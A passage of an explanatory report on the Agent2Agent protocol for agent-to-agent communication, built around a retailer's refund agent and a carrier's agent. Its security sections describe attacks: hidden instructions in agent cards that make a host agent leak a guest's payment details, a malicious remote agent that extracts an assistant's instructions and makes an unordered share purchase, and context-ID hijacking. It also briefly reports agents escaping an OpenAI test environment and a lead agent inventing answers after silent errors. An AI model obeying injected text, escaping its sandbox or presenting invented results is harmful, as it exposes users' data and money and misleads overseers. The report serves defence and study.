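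| Web callback, or webhook | The carrier's agent calls a web address that the retailer has registered | Four calls | The retailer needs an address that outsiders can reach |

Polling works with every A2A agent. The other two work only if the card declares them under `capabilities`.

Streaming suits short jobs that someone is watching. If the connection drops, the retailer's agent can reconnect and first receives the task's current state. It may have missed some progress messages, but it can still get the result.

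A webhook suits the depot search best. The carrier's agent must try to send each notice at least once, but it may give up after repeated failures, so the retailer should also poll a few times a day. The same notice may also arrive twice, so the retailer needs the safeguard against paying a refund twice here too.

### An agent that callers can't see into

The specification lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles. The retailer sees the carrier's card, the task's state and whatever the carrier's agent sends, but not the agent's model, memory, tools or plan. It can't tell whether the agent uses a model at all, because a simple script that looks up parcel numbers could send the same answer.

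The carrier doesn't have to show its customers how it searches its depots, and it can replace its model or reorganise its databases without the retailer having to change anything. An engineer who connects two agents built with different frameworks needs to understand only the messages between them.

Opacity also explains much of the rest of the protocol. The retailer's agent can't see what information the search lacks, so the two waiting states give the carrier's agent a standard way to ask for it. The retailer also can't reach the program doing the search, so it can only request that the search be cancelled.

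Because of this opacity, a careful search and a guess can produce exactly the same artifact. The retailer could require the carrier, by contract, to include the time and place of the last scan. It couldn't verify these details through A2A, but an implausible scan, such as one dated before the order, would be a reason to hold the refund. Opacity also leaves gaps in the retailer's records, such as the missing spans in the trace of the coffee machine refund.

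Agents are opaque to each other by default, but they can share more through A2A extensions, which add agreed data to messages and artifacts. A company that runs the agents at both ends, such as the cloud data company Eon, can inspect them both anyway. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon used A2A when it moved three specialist agents out of its main assistant's program. Its engineers would choose the protocol again, although they found that it didn't carry the identity of the person asking or enough provenance for a second person to check an answer.

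### How one agent uses both A2A and MCP

MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A connects it to other agents. The refund needs both:

```
retailer's agent ──MCP──> order records, refund tool
       │
      A2A
       │
carrier's agent ───MCP──> scan records, depot inventory
```

With an MCP tool, the calling agent picks a function and fills in its arguments, such as the order number and amount for the refund. With A2A, it describes what it wants, and the remote agent works out how to do it. The carrier's agent might check the scan records, find no scans for the past six days and then search the depot's inventory, without the retailer seeing either call.

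This also affects what a policy engine can check. A rule can check the amount in a call to `issue_refund` against a $500 limit. But if the retailer's agent sends another agent the message "compensate this customer fairly", there is no amount to check, so the limit has to apply wherever the other agent makes the payment.

A plain tracking tool would probably serve the retailer better for a simple question like "Is parcel 7710 lost?" It would be cheaper and faster, and no second model could misread the question. A2A is worth the extra complexity when the work takes a long time or involves questions and approvals along the way, as the depot search does.

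### What rival protocols do differently

An A2A exchange is between a caller and a remote agent. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), a security benchmark, compares this arrangement with two alternatives, ANP and BCS. ANP is built for decentralised discovery, so that agents in different organisations can find and call one another. In BCS, a central service coordinates the participants. A central service would presumably make it easier to record everything in one place, but the retailer and the carrier would both have to trust whoever runs it.

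IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which has since merged into A2A, gave messages more structure. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes ACP message types for making, accepting, rejecting and countering a proposal. If the carrier offered $300 in compensation and the retailer wanted $430, software could recognise the retailer's reply as a counter-offer from its type. In A2A's core format, the counter-offer is ordinary message content that the receiving agent has to interpret.

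### From Google's release to version 1.0

Google released A2A in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June. ACP merged into A2A that August. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed on 12 March 2026. On 17 August, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. The Agentic AI Foundation argues in *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) that neutral governance protects users from the product decisions of a single vendor. Such protection matters for a protocol whose supporters include direct competitors, although neutral governance doesn't prevent disruptive changes.

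Version 1.0 was disruptive. Ghumare, who wrote one of the early guides, says almost all the details about individual fields in the 2025 guides are now wrong.

| In guides from 2025 | In version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Card at `/.well-known/agent.json` | Card at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` (since July 2025) |
| One `url` in the card | An ordered list, `supportedInterfaces` |
| `tasks/send` or `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
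| State `completed` | State `TASK_STATE_COMPLETED` |
| Text labelled `"kind": "text"` | A field named `text`, without a label |

Even the specification isn't entirely consistent. Its list of card fields includes `securityRequirements`, but its sample card calls the field `security`.

Developers needed months to catch up. The project's JavaScript toolkit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, and MuleSoft's connector for business software followed on 3 August, according to the company's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026). An agent can serve both old and new callers by listing separate interfaces for versions 0.3 and 1.0 in its card.

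### Declared support and actual use

A2A started with more than 50 supporting organisations. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) put the number above 150 in April 2026. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) counted "over 100 technology companies" in the same month, so the two may have counted different things. Neither number measures use, because an organisation can declare support without running any A2A agents.

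Google, Microsoft and AWS have all built A2A into their agent platforms, which means many companies could adopt it with little effort. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* lists 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations, which is good evidence that people are developing the protocol.

There is less evidence of use. The Linux Foundation reports live deployments in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations but gives no volumes. The Agentic AI Foundation names a few companies. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and the agents inside apps. The messaging app WeChat is connecting to Huawei's and other phone makers' assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them. If many people use these features, phones could account for much of A2A's traffic, but the foundation gives no user numbers.

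In the best independent measurement of the protocol's use on the public internet, *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones, or about one per 116,000 domains. This count misses agents inside company networks, where much of the use may be. It probably also misses cards on subdomains, since only registered domains were probed. Many cards in the older format were probably missed too, since a valid card had to contain all eight fields that version 1.0 requires. The true number of public agents could be several times higher, but it would still be very small.

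Other observers also report little use of A2A. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) reported in November that only five of 22 AI firms use it. In *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, Dougherty (2026), a developer who recommends the protocol, writes that usage is low despite support in many frameworks, and that even advanced multi-agent systems still tend to run on a single machine. Agents on one machine can exchange work through their shared harness, so they have little need for A2A. The retailer's software may therefore support A2A long before its carrier has an agent to connect to.

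## How Agent2Agent affects security

Once the carrier has an A2A agent, the retailer will send the agent customers' details and pay refunds based partly on what it reports. Before the retailer does this, the two companies have to settle three questions, and A2A helps much more with the first two than with the third.

| Question | What version 1.0 supplies | What the companies must settle |
|---|---|---|
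| Who published this agent card? | An optional digital signature | Whose signatures to trust |
| Who is calling? | Ordinary web logins, listed in the card | How each caller gets its credentials |
| What may the caller do? | A duty to check every request | What a permission covers, how long it lasts and how to withdraw it |

### Signing an agent card

The card tells the retailer's agent where to send requests and how to log in, so anyone who can alter it can redirect customers' data. The carrier can make such changes detectable by signing the card with a private key that only it holds. Its software does this in three steps:

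1. It removes the signature field and most fields that hold only a default value.
2. It writes the rest in a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that every program produces exactly the same text.
3. It calculates the signature from this text and a short header that names the key and the signing method:

signature = Sign(private key, header + canonical card)

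The retailer's software repeats the first two steps on the card it received, then uses the carrier's public key to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed even one letter of the address. It also fails on a genuine card if the two programs treat empty fields differently.

According to the documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, an encrypted web connection protects the card only in transit, while the signature stays with it in a cache or registry. Signing therefore adds the most protection when the retailer gets the card from somewhere other than the carrier's website. It also helps if an intruder takes over that website, provided the carrier keeps its private key elsewhere. But signing is voluntary. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper that cites the specification as it stood on 2 November, notes that an unsigned card still conforms.

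The header may include a link to the public key. The retailer's software shouldn't simply trust that link, because an impostor could sign a false card with their own key and link to that key. It is safer for the carrier to hand over its public key when the companies sign their contract. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, adds that the retailer needs to decide which signing methods it accepts and what happens when the carrier withdraws a key.

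A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the agent is honest or competent. The carrier could sign a card that advertises depot searches while its agent only reads the tracking database. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the version 1.0 specification, proposes that independent bodies sign individual skills. An auditor could then vouch that the carrier's agent can search depots, though not that it did so for parcel 7710.

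### Logging in at another company

The card lists the login methods the carrier accepts, such as a secret key or OAuth, a common web standard for issuing access tokens. The retailer obtains a credential outside A2A and attaches it to its requests, and the carrier's agent must check it on every request. Both companies can keep their existing login systems, whose weaknesses their security teams already know.

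Registering agents takes more work as the number of partners grows. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an August 2026 proposal from an open-source project on agent identity, explains that someone has to register each agent with each partner, exchange a secret and manage it from then on. A retailer with five agents and three carriers would need 15 registrations. A draft standard called Client ID Metadata Documents would remove this step by making the agent's ID a web address on the retailer's own domain, where the carrier's login server could find the agent's public key. MCP's specification already recommends this method for companies that have not previously registered with each other.

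If the retailer wanted proof that a carrier is allowed to handle medicines, it would need a statement from a regulator, because a login doesn't prove qualifications. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) recommends using verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. The A2A Project's *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) would add them to A2A tasks, but it is experimental and may change in ways that break existing software.

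### What the caller may do

The specification requires the carrier's agent to check permissions on every request and to show each caller only the tasks it is allowed to see. The carrier decides what those permissions are. The A2A Project's 2025 guide, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, suggests separate permissions for each skill, so the carrier could let the retailer trace parcels but not redirect them.

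This is hard because an A2A request doesn't name a skill. The carrier's card lists `trace-parcel`, but the message contains only the question "Is parcel 7710 lost?", so the carrier's agent has to work out which skill to use. As AGNTCY points out, a policy engine that examines the message has no skill name to compare with its rules. The carrier can still enforce its rule one step later, when its agent calls the internal tool that redirects parcels, but by then the agent's model has already read the message.

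A2A is even less specific about approvals. Suppose the carrier's agent pauses the depot search to ask for approval, and Maria allows it to open an unlabelled box. A2A carries the request but doesn't define what her approval covers, how long it lasts or how she can withdraw it. A working draft of the specification, which AGNTCY quotes, explicitly leaves those matters to the agent, the issuer of the credential or an extension. The draft also forbids agents from assuming that an approval covers later messages in the same task, so the carrier's agent should ask again before it opens a second box, unless the companies have agreed otherwise.

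### How authority widens along a chain

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to find the missing coffee machine. The assistant asks the carrier's agent, which asks a local courier's agent to search a van.

| Request | Credential | What the credential allows |
|---|---|---|
| Maria to her assistant | Maria's login | Handling the orders assigned to her |
| Assistant to the carrier's agent | The retailer's | Tracing and redirecting all the retailer's parcels |
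| Carrier's agent to the courier's agent | The carrier's | Tracing and redirecting every parcel the courier delivers for the carrier |

Maria wanted to know about one parcel. By the third request, the credential covers parcels from the carrier's other customers too, and a prompt injection that reached the carrier's agent could misuse all of that authority. Every agent has logged in correctly. To keep authority from growing, each step would have to allow no more than the step before:

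P₁ ⊇ P₂ ⊇ P₃,

where Pᵢ is the set of actions allowed at step i and ⊇ means "contains all of". In the table, the sets grow instead. AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, likewise argues that broad OAuth tokens can't restrain sub-agents that pass data on through several services.

The courier also cannot tell that Maria started the search. Lotfi and colleagues explain that A2A messages carry no user identity, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. This becomes a problem when the courier's agent needs approval to open a parcel. Its request travels back through the carrier's agent to the assistant, and to Maria it appears to come from her own assistant. The request has to include an explanation, which any agent along the way could have rewritten.

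If Maria sends a credential back through the same chain, the carrier's agent could copy it and reuse it later. The specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them, or making them usable only by that agent. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody can do either reliably because the protocol doesn't identify that agent.

### Permission for a single task

A permission could instead name the user, the agents and the task. AGNTCY has published a sample token of this kind. For the depot search, it might contain the following:

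| Field | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| User | Maria | Systems can refuse anything Maria couldn't approve |
| Agents | The carrier's agent, at the request of Maria's assistant | The log shows who acted for whom |
| Task | The depot search for parcel 7710 | The token doesn't work for other tasks |
| Action and object | Open one particular box | The agent can't redirect parcels |
| Key | The carrier's agent's public key | A thief also needs the matching private key |
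| Expiry | In ten minutes | The permission ends even if nobody withdraws it |

AGNTCY doesn't issue these tokens yet. Its current software checks each tool call against a list of tools the agent may use, and can hold a call until a person approves it. The agent keeps these permissions from one task to the next. The new design still lacks a way for the caller to declare which operation it wants, a link between the existing approval rules and A2A's paused state, and an agreed token format.

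The declaration would be an A2A extension, and it could only narrow what the caller may do. If Maria's assistant declares "trace parcel 7710", the carrier's agent can refuse to redirect the parcel, even though the retailer's credential would allow it. If declarations could add permissions, an attacker would declare the ones it wanted. The token can't enforce Maria's overall goal of finding the coffee machine, because the goal is written in ordinary prose and no server can compare a tool call with it.

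The carrier's agent would still have to judge whether a message matches its declaration, and a prompt injection might mislead the agent, so a check at the tool is more dependable. AGNTCY also somewhat oversells the idea with its opening example, an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Narrower credentials might have limited what the agents could reach after escaping, but they wouldn't have fixed the flaw.

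### The internet drafts

Several groups have submitted competing designs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. These drafts expire after six months unless someone updates them, and publication doesn't mean that the IETF endorses them. *AAP*, a July draft (IETF, 2026), describes short-lived grants for specific capabilities, signed statements that one agent has delegated a capability to another, and a way to withdraw permissions across organisations within a fixed time. *A2A Trust*, a September draft (IETF, 2026), defines grants between organisations and formats for policies and audit entries. If the retailer adopts AAP and the carrier adopts A2A Trust, they may be no better off, since neither can count on the other's system to understand its grants.

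*SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) instead addresses how an A2A agent can prove some facts about itself without revealing the rest. A newer draft had replaced it by September, so a company that builds on any of these designs should expect to rebuild.

The draft *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Peng, 2026) takes the opposite approach. The agent collects all the permissions a job will need and asks for them at once, which reduces approval fatigue by sparing the user repeated requests. But the refund agent would then already be able to pay while it was still reading the carrier's reply, when a prompt injection is most likely to reach it. As a compromise, Maria could approve the whole plan once, and the login server could issue each permission only when its step begins.

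The retailer doesn't have to wait for a winner to ask the carrier for short-lived OAuth tokens that allow only tracing.

### Instructions hidden in agent cards

Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulated hotel booking. A host agent collected agent cards from several remote agents and put their full text into its model's input, next to the guest's name, travel dates and payment card details. One card's description contained hidden instructions that caused the model to send the guest's details to an outside address. The model then booked the hotel as usual, so the guest would have had no reason to suspect anything.

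The article gives no success rate and promotes a Keysight product that tests for this attack, but it shows which design choices made the theft possible. The host agent had a tool that could send data to any web address, though it had little need for one to book a hotel. A gateway that let the agent contact only approved addresses would have stopped the transfer regardless of what the card contained. A signature wouldn't have helped, because a malicious agent can sign its own card.

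Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for this kind of manipulation in the 310 public cards they had found. Two people reviewed every card and classified 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card's description contained an instruction for models to recommend its agent above others for questions about cryptocurrency. This is closer to pushy advertising than to theft, so the cards give little sign that criminals were using A2A at the time of the study.

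The researchers then tested whether a separate model, with no tools or memory, could recognise bad cards before an agent used them. They planted 600 manipulations of ten kinds in copies of 60 harmless cards, and also tested the models on the 310 original cards. The table shows results for four of the nine models.

| Model | Planted attacks caught | Unaltered copies wrongly flagged | Suspicious or malicious public cards caught | Harmless public cards wrongly flagged |
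|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 0.7% |

The choice of model matters a great deal. On the public cards, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 bad ones and 14 harmless ones, few enough for one person to check in an afternoon. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 bad cards but also nearly half of the harmless ones. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues measured only whether models recognised bad cards, not how often those cards would have fooled a working agent or whether agents with harmless cards behaved well.

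A retailer with three carriers has a simpler option. An employee can read the three cards, approve them and store a hash of each. If a card changes, the software stops using it until someone has read the new version. The hash check also catches an agent that turns malicious after approval and rewrites its card, but not one that changes its behaviour without changing its card.

### A malicious agent in a long conversation

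The remote agent can also attack after the retailer has accepted its card. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this with a financial assistant that could see a customer's portfolio and buy shares. The assistant asked for market news from a remote research agent that the researchers had made malicious.

In the first demonstration, the research agent replied with a series of harmless-looking follow-up questions. The assistant answered them and gradually revealed its instructions, its list of tools and its earlier conversation with the customer. In the second, the research agent added its own requests to the exchange, and the assistant bought ten shares that the customer hadn't ordered. Both times the customer received the market news as expected, and an ordinary chat window would probably have shown nothing else.

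Unit 42 says it hasn't seen the attack in real use and that the demonstrations reveal no flaw in A2A itself. Any protocol that lets two agents converse would allow the attack. The demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 doesn't report how often it succeeds or how well it works against newer models.

The team recommends four defences, and they don't all help against both attacks:

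| Defence | Unauthorised purchase | Leak through follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| A person confirms sensitive actions outside the chat | Stops it, if the person reads the request | No help, unless replies also need approval |
| Software checks that the conversation stays on topic | May catch it | May miss questions that sound relevant |
| Signed agent cards | No help if the agent is the one it claims to be | The same |
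| The user can see what the agents are doing | Helps if the user is watching | The same, but the data may already be gone |

A better defence against leaks is to give the agent that talks to outsiders access to very little information. The retailer could use a separate agent to deal with the carrier, with access to parcel numbers and delivery postcodes but not to payment details or other orders. If the carrier's agent requested anything else, the harness would pass the request to an employee.

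### What researchers have tested

*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) compared A2A with ACP and CORAL, a protocol with built-in payments, using a list of 14 weaknesses. It tested software for ACP and CORAL but judged A2A from earlier publications, and it was finished in November 2025, four months before A2A version 1.0. Some of its criticisms still apply, such as that A2A doesn't limit how long a token lasts and has no standard for fine-grained permissions. Other details don't match the current version. For example, the paper describes role-based permissions as part of A2A, but version 1.0 lets each agent use its own system. The comparison is therefore poor evidence about which protocol is safer today.

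Lotfi and colleagues used language models to break version 1.0 of the Agent2Agent specification into 929 statements and to build a map of 37 states that an exchange can be in, with 76 possible moves between them. They then searched the map for harmful sequences that can occur even when everyone follows every rule and uses every optional safeguard, including card signatures. The search produced 17 candidates, though it is not known how many weaknesses it missed. The software rejected one candidate, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11, discarded four as false alarms and found one duplicate.

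The 11 include the loss of the user's identity along a chain and the unproven claims about skills. Some of the others could stop work altogether. For example, A2A sets no time limit on a paused task, and two agents that have delegated work to each other can wait forever. The retailer can deal with both problems by setting its own deadline.

A context ID links the tasks in one conversation. Lotfi and colleagues also report that another customer of the carrier who learned the retailer's context ID could add a task to that conversation and receive an answer based on the retailer's earlier messages. They say that A2A's permission checks cover tasks but not contexts, and propose that each context should belong to whoever created it. Developers could also read the specification as covering contexts, since it requires checks for "tasks and other resources". A careful developer would probably protect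 contexts already, but the rule is ambiguous and needs rewriting. Until then, context IDs should be long and random, unlike the `ctx-12` in the earlier example.

The team analysed the text of the specification and didn't attack any running agents. It used formal models to check three of its proposed fixes and reported its two most serious findings to the A2A project, whose steering committee is working with the team on changes. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe a benchmark, A2ASecBench, that attacks A2A systems in six ways. It appeared at a 2026 conference whose deadline fell before version 1.0 was released, so it presumably tested an older version. There still seem to be no good measurements of how well live systems built on version 1.0 resist attack.

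### Whether A2A should stop prompt injection

AuthZed argues that because A2A omits authorisation by design, companies that rely on ordinary gateways are exposed to poisoned messages. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents*, written in coordination with Google, argues instead that the protocol supports secure communication and that the risks come from how companies implement and use it.

The second view is more convincing on prompt injection. A2A has to carry ordinary language, and no message format can separate a harmful sentence from a harmless one, just as the email standard can't recognise fraud. "Please send the customer's address" may be a reasonable request from a carrier and an attack from a market research agent. Only the receiving agent's operator knows which data the agent holds and which tools it can call, so the operator should set the filters and limits.

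But this reply doesn't justify the gaps in authorisation. The retailer can install a filter on its own, whereas a permission that covers one parcel for ten minutes works only if the carrier's systems can interpret it and refuse everything else. Lotfi and colleagues make this argument for their proposed record of the delegation chain, which every participant would have to enforce, and it applies equally to the scope and expiry of permissions. A2A can't prevent an agent from accepting a false message, but a common permission format would limit what the agent could do as a result.

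### What a shared standard improves

Without A2A, the retailer would build a private connection to each of its three carriers, each with its own login, error messages and retry rules, and its engineers could forget a permission check in any of them. A2A requires encryption for live systems and a permission check on every request. According to Ghumare, the official toolkits for Python and JavaScript include functions for signing cards and checking signatures, so developers don't have to write this delicate code themselves. The project also has a tool that inspects an agent's messages for errors and a test kit that checks whether its toolkits work together. These tools find departures from the standard, but an agent that passes them can still give its callers far too much access.

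Outside researchers are also more likely to study a public standard. Lotfi's team could report a weakness once and have it corrected for everyone, while a similar mistake in a private connection might go unnoticed for years. But until the weakness is corrected, every company that follows the standard may share it.

Private connections do have one security advantage, since they usually limit what a reply can contain. A simple tracking service returns a parcel number and a status from a fixed list, which leaves no room for hidden instructions. A2A agents can return any text. The retailer can restore much of the old protection by agreeing with the carrier on four possible answers, such as "lost" and "in transit", and having the harness discard everything else before the model reads the reply. This filter would also remove the carrier's explanations and questions, so it suits the question about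 parcel 7710 better than the two-day depot search.

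## How Agent2Agent affects monitoring and accountability

Filtering the carrier's replies protects the refund agent from hidden instructions, but it doesn't help anyone check whether parcel 7710 was really lost. When the retailer has another company's agent answer that question, much of the evidence behind the refund stays with that company.

### What each company can record

| | The retailer can record | Only the carrier can record |
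|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent card and its signature | The model and its instructions |
| Request | The message, its time, the task ID and the credential used | How the agent interpreted the message |
| Progress | The states that the carrier reports | Tool calls and failed attempts |
| Result | The artifact containing "lost" | The scan records behind it |
| Further delegation | Nothing, unless the carrier reports it | Which other agents it asked, and their answers |

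The retailer should save its share of the record as the work happens, because it may not be able to retrieve it later. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets the carrier return fewer of a task's messages than the retailer requests, and a list of tasks omits the results unless the retailer asks for them. Ghumare warns that the default storage keeps tasks only in memory, so a carrier using it would lose them in a restart.

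*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the caller's identity, task description, access token, time and outcome of every A2A exchange. If the log were stolen, the thief could use any tokens that still worked. The guide's sample entry is safer because it records the token's permissions instead of the token itself.

An auditor who reads the retailer's log a month later can confirm that the agent asked about the right parcel, received the reply "lost" and paid $430 as the policy allows, but cannot tell whether anyone searched the depot.

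### Joining the two companies' traces

The retailer's agent can send its trace ID with the question, in a header like this one:

```
traceparent: 00-4f1a92c07be34d5586a1c3f0e97b2d14-7c20be19a5d3f648-01
```

It contains the IDs of the trace and the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the caller is probably recording the trace. If the carrier's software adopts these IDs, the two companies' records join up like those of two agents inside the retailer:

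```
invoke_agent carrier-agent              retailer's record
└── invoke_agent parcel-agent           carrier's record
    ├── execute_tool read_scans         last scan six days ago
    ├── invoke_agent courier-agent      not on the van
    └── chat                            lost
```

The auditor could now see that nobody searched the depot.

For this to work, the retailer has to send the identifiers, the carrier has to keep them, and one company has to show its spans to the other. Openlayer, a monitoring vendor, says that A2A's Python and JavaScript toolkits can pass the identifiers automatically, but a single trace appears only if both agents send their telemetry to the same service. An A2A extension from Aion standardises how the caller sends identifiers but doesn't require the other agent to return any. The A2A Project's guide says only that agents "should" use trace headers.

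Two companies that both strictly follow ordinary security advice will also end up with separate traces. Splunk's *Application instrumentation recommendations* advises companies not to accept trace headers from outside their trust boundary. OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* suggests ignoring or cleaning identifiers from untrusted sources, and perhaps not sending any to outsiders, since they may reveal how internal systems work. W3C's *Trace Context* describes how attackers could forge trace IDs to make monitoring data unusable, or mark every request for recording to run up the victim's bill.

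As a reasonable compromise, the carrier can start its own trace and store the retailer's trace ID in an ordinary field, but only for partners that have logged in. The carrier then decides what to record, and staff can still find the matching trace during a dispute.

The companies can also match records without trace headers. *The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) proposes four ways to link an agent's work to a business order, in order to calculate each order's AI cost. The software tries trace headers first, then A2A or MCP metadata, then business keys such as an order number, and finally an estimate based on timing and the agent's identity. It stores the method and a confidence level with each match and leaves doubtful records unassigned. In a simulation of 20,000 synthetic transactions, the software assigned more than 99% of the cost to orders even when no trace headers got through. That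 figure includes any cost assigned to the wrong order.

For the refund, both companies have the parcel number. But if the retailer asked about parcel 7710 on Monday and again on Wednesday, the task ID would show which enquiry produced the answer "lost", while the parcel number alone would not.

Multi-agent systems need a record of who delegated what in addition to trace IDs, because one delegated job can produce several traces and one trace can include work for several jobs. For example, a retailer's request might start a two-day depot search that produces a new trace every time someone checks a shelf. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for distributed agents, therefore records a delegation ID and its parent alongside the trace and span IDs.

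### What Eon learned from running A2A

The most detailed public account of these problems comes from Eon, the cloud data company mentioned earlier. Its assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a customer's cloud systems, sales records, support cases and call transcripts. A lead agent picks a specialist, passes it the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run in the same service as the lead agent and need no protocol. Rachel Neriya Schifter, writing for the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, explains why three had to move out:

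- The triage agent holds credentials for live systems that Buzz shouldn't have, and Eon releases it together with its backend software.
- The Eon agent manages the company's definitions of tables and business measures, and changes whenever the data model does.
- Customers may want to connect agents that they built themselves, whose code Eon will never see.

Eon could have written separate private connections for its data agent and the triage agent, but not for agents it had never seen, so it needed a common protocol. With A2A, a customer's administrator enters an agent's address and login details, and Buzz reads the agent's card and can start sending it questions. A separate setting determines whether Buzz may choose the agent by itself or use it only when a user names it.

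Eon then found that A2A had no standard place for the identity of the person asking, which affects the answers because "active customer" can mean different things to different teams. Eon put the user's name into the context ID, where the remote agent reads it. The name alone doesn't prove who is asking, since a caller could write anyone's name there, but the Eon agent also uses that person's own token to read the data catalogue. Schifter warns others against copying the method without thought. It works because Eon runs both the caller and the remote agent, and version 1.0 of A2A discourages callers from inventing context IDs unless they understand how the other agent will process them.

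The biggest gap was provenance. The lead agent received answers such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" without being told which tables they came from, how old the data was or what "succeeded" meant, and it repeated them as fact. Eon wrote an extension that attaches the database query, the definitions, the sources and their age, and any caveats. Users can open these details under the answer. When an answer draws on several sources, the lead agent bases its warning on the oldest.

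If this extra data is malformed, Buzz silently drops it and shows the answer anyway. That is sensible for a question about last week's tasks, because the answer is still useful without sources. But the retailer should hold the refund if the evidence for "lost" is missing.

Eon then ran into three more problems in live use:

- **Timeouts.** The software waited for each complete answer over a single connection, but a gateway closed connections after 60 seconds. Long jobs worked on an engineer's own computer and failed at exactly 60 seconds in live use, including every retry. Streaming progress updates fixed this.
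- **Invented answers.** Some errors arrived without any text, and the agent framework dropped them. The lead agent received nothing, didn't register that anything was missing, and answered from what it already had. Eon now adds text to every error. At first this made the lead agent keep citing one old failure, so Eon had to instruct it to try again.
- **Full memory.** The remote agent kept adding to its conversation history until it exceeded what its model could read. Conversations worked for about twenty minutes and then began to fail. Eon now changes part of the context ID to start a fresh conversation.

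The invented answers are the most worrying of these for the retailer. If the carrier's agent failed without returning any text, the refund agent might tell the customer that the carrier had confirmed the loss. A policy that requires a recorded reply from the carrier would still block the payment.

Eon needed about 400 lines of its own code to make delegation reliable, and Schifter says adopting A2A added failure modes instead of removing them. Eon would choose A2A again because customers can add agents without a new release of Buzz and Eon can update the triage and data agents separately.

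This is one company's experience, published by the foundation that hosts A2A. Schifter doesn't report how often the failures occurred or how many customers have connected an agent. Eon was still using version 0.3. It also wrote both the triage and data agents, so it could repair both ends of those connections, which the retailer can't do with its carrier.

### One message format, but longer chains

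With A2A, the retailer can use the same gateway rules for all three carriers because every request has the same operations and task states. A rule could log every task and alert staff when one has been open for more than two days. The A2A Project recommends this kind of central control for agents that outsiders can reach. In an example from a proposal by Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, a gateway blocks an agent's request to delete customer data and records the refusal under the caller's trace ID. The example uses MCP, but a gateway could treat A2A requests the same way.

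A common format also makes it easier to compare carriers. If one carrier's agent reported 200 parcels lost last month and 14 of them later turned up, at least 7% of its "lost" answers were wrong. The retailer can measure this without access to the agent's internals. It finds the errors too late to prevent those refunds, but it can then stop relying on that carrier's reports.

A2A makes it easy to add agents that the first caller can't see. If every agent asked three others, a request three levels deep would reach 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 agents, and the first caller would exchange messages with only three of them. Real chains are probably much shorter, given how little A2A seems to be used, but no one seems to have measured their length.

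A2A changes the answers a retailer receives more than it changes how much the retailer can see of a carrier's workings. Companies used subcontractors long before A2A, and a carrier's ordinary tracking service also hides its workings. Schifter distinguishes MCP from A2A by who decides what an answer means. A tracking tool returns "last scanned six days ago" and the retailer decides whether that counts as lost, whereas an agent returns "lost" because the carrier has already decided. Over several hops, a courier's "probably not on the van" can become the carrier's "lost" and then the retailer's "confirmed loss".

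The benefit of uniform records probably outweighs this loss of detail when a question goes directly to one known carrier. The trade-off gets worse with each additional company, because the retailer's gateway can check only the messages that reach it.

### Asking for the evidence along with the answer

The carrier could use an A2A extension to attach the last scan, its definition of "lost" and the names of any other companies it asked. Eon has its own format, which suits database queries, and Schifter plans to propose it to the A2A community.

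*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general format from Google called ResponseTrace, which lists the tools and agents that the remote agent called. If the courier's agent also supports ResponseTrace, its list can appear inside the carrier's. Google presents the extension as in use but names no company that uses it.

Such fields need little computing power. Getting the carrier to reveal which subcontractors and systems it uses is harder, because A2A was designed to let it keep that information private. The list could also be wrong or incomplete, since the carrier's own software writes it.

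### Signed receipts

If the carrier later denies having reported the parcel lost, the retailer has only its own log, which it could have edited. A receipt signed by the carrier would settle that point. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a system called Sello in which the service that receives a request signs the record of it. For the refund, it would work like this:

1. The retailer's access token includes a public key for encrypting receipts.
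2. The carrier's service answers the question and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and hashes of the question and answer.
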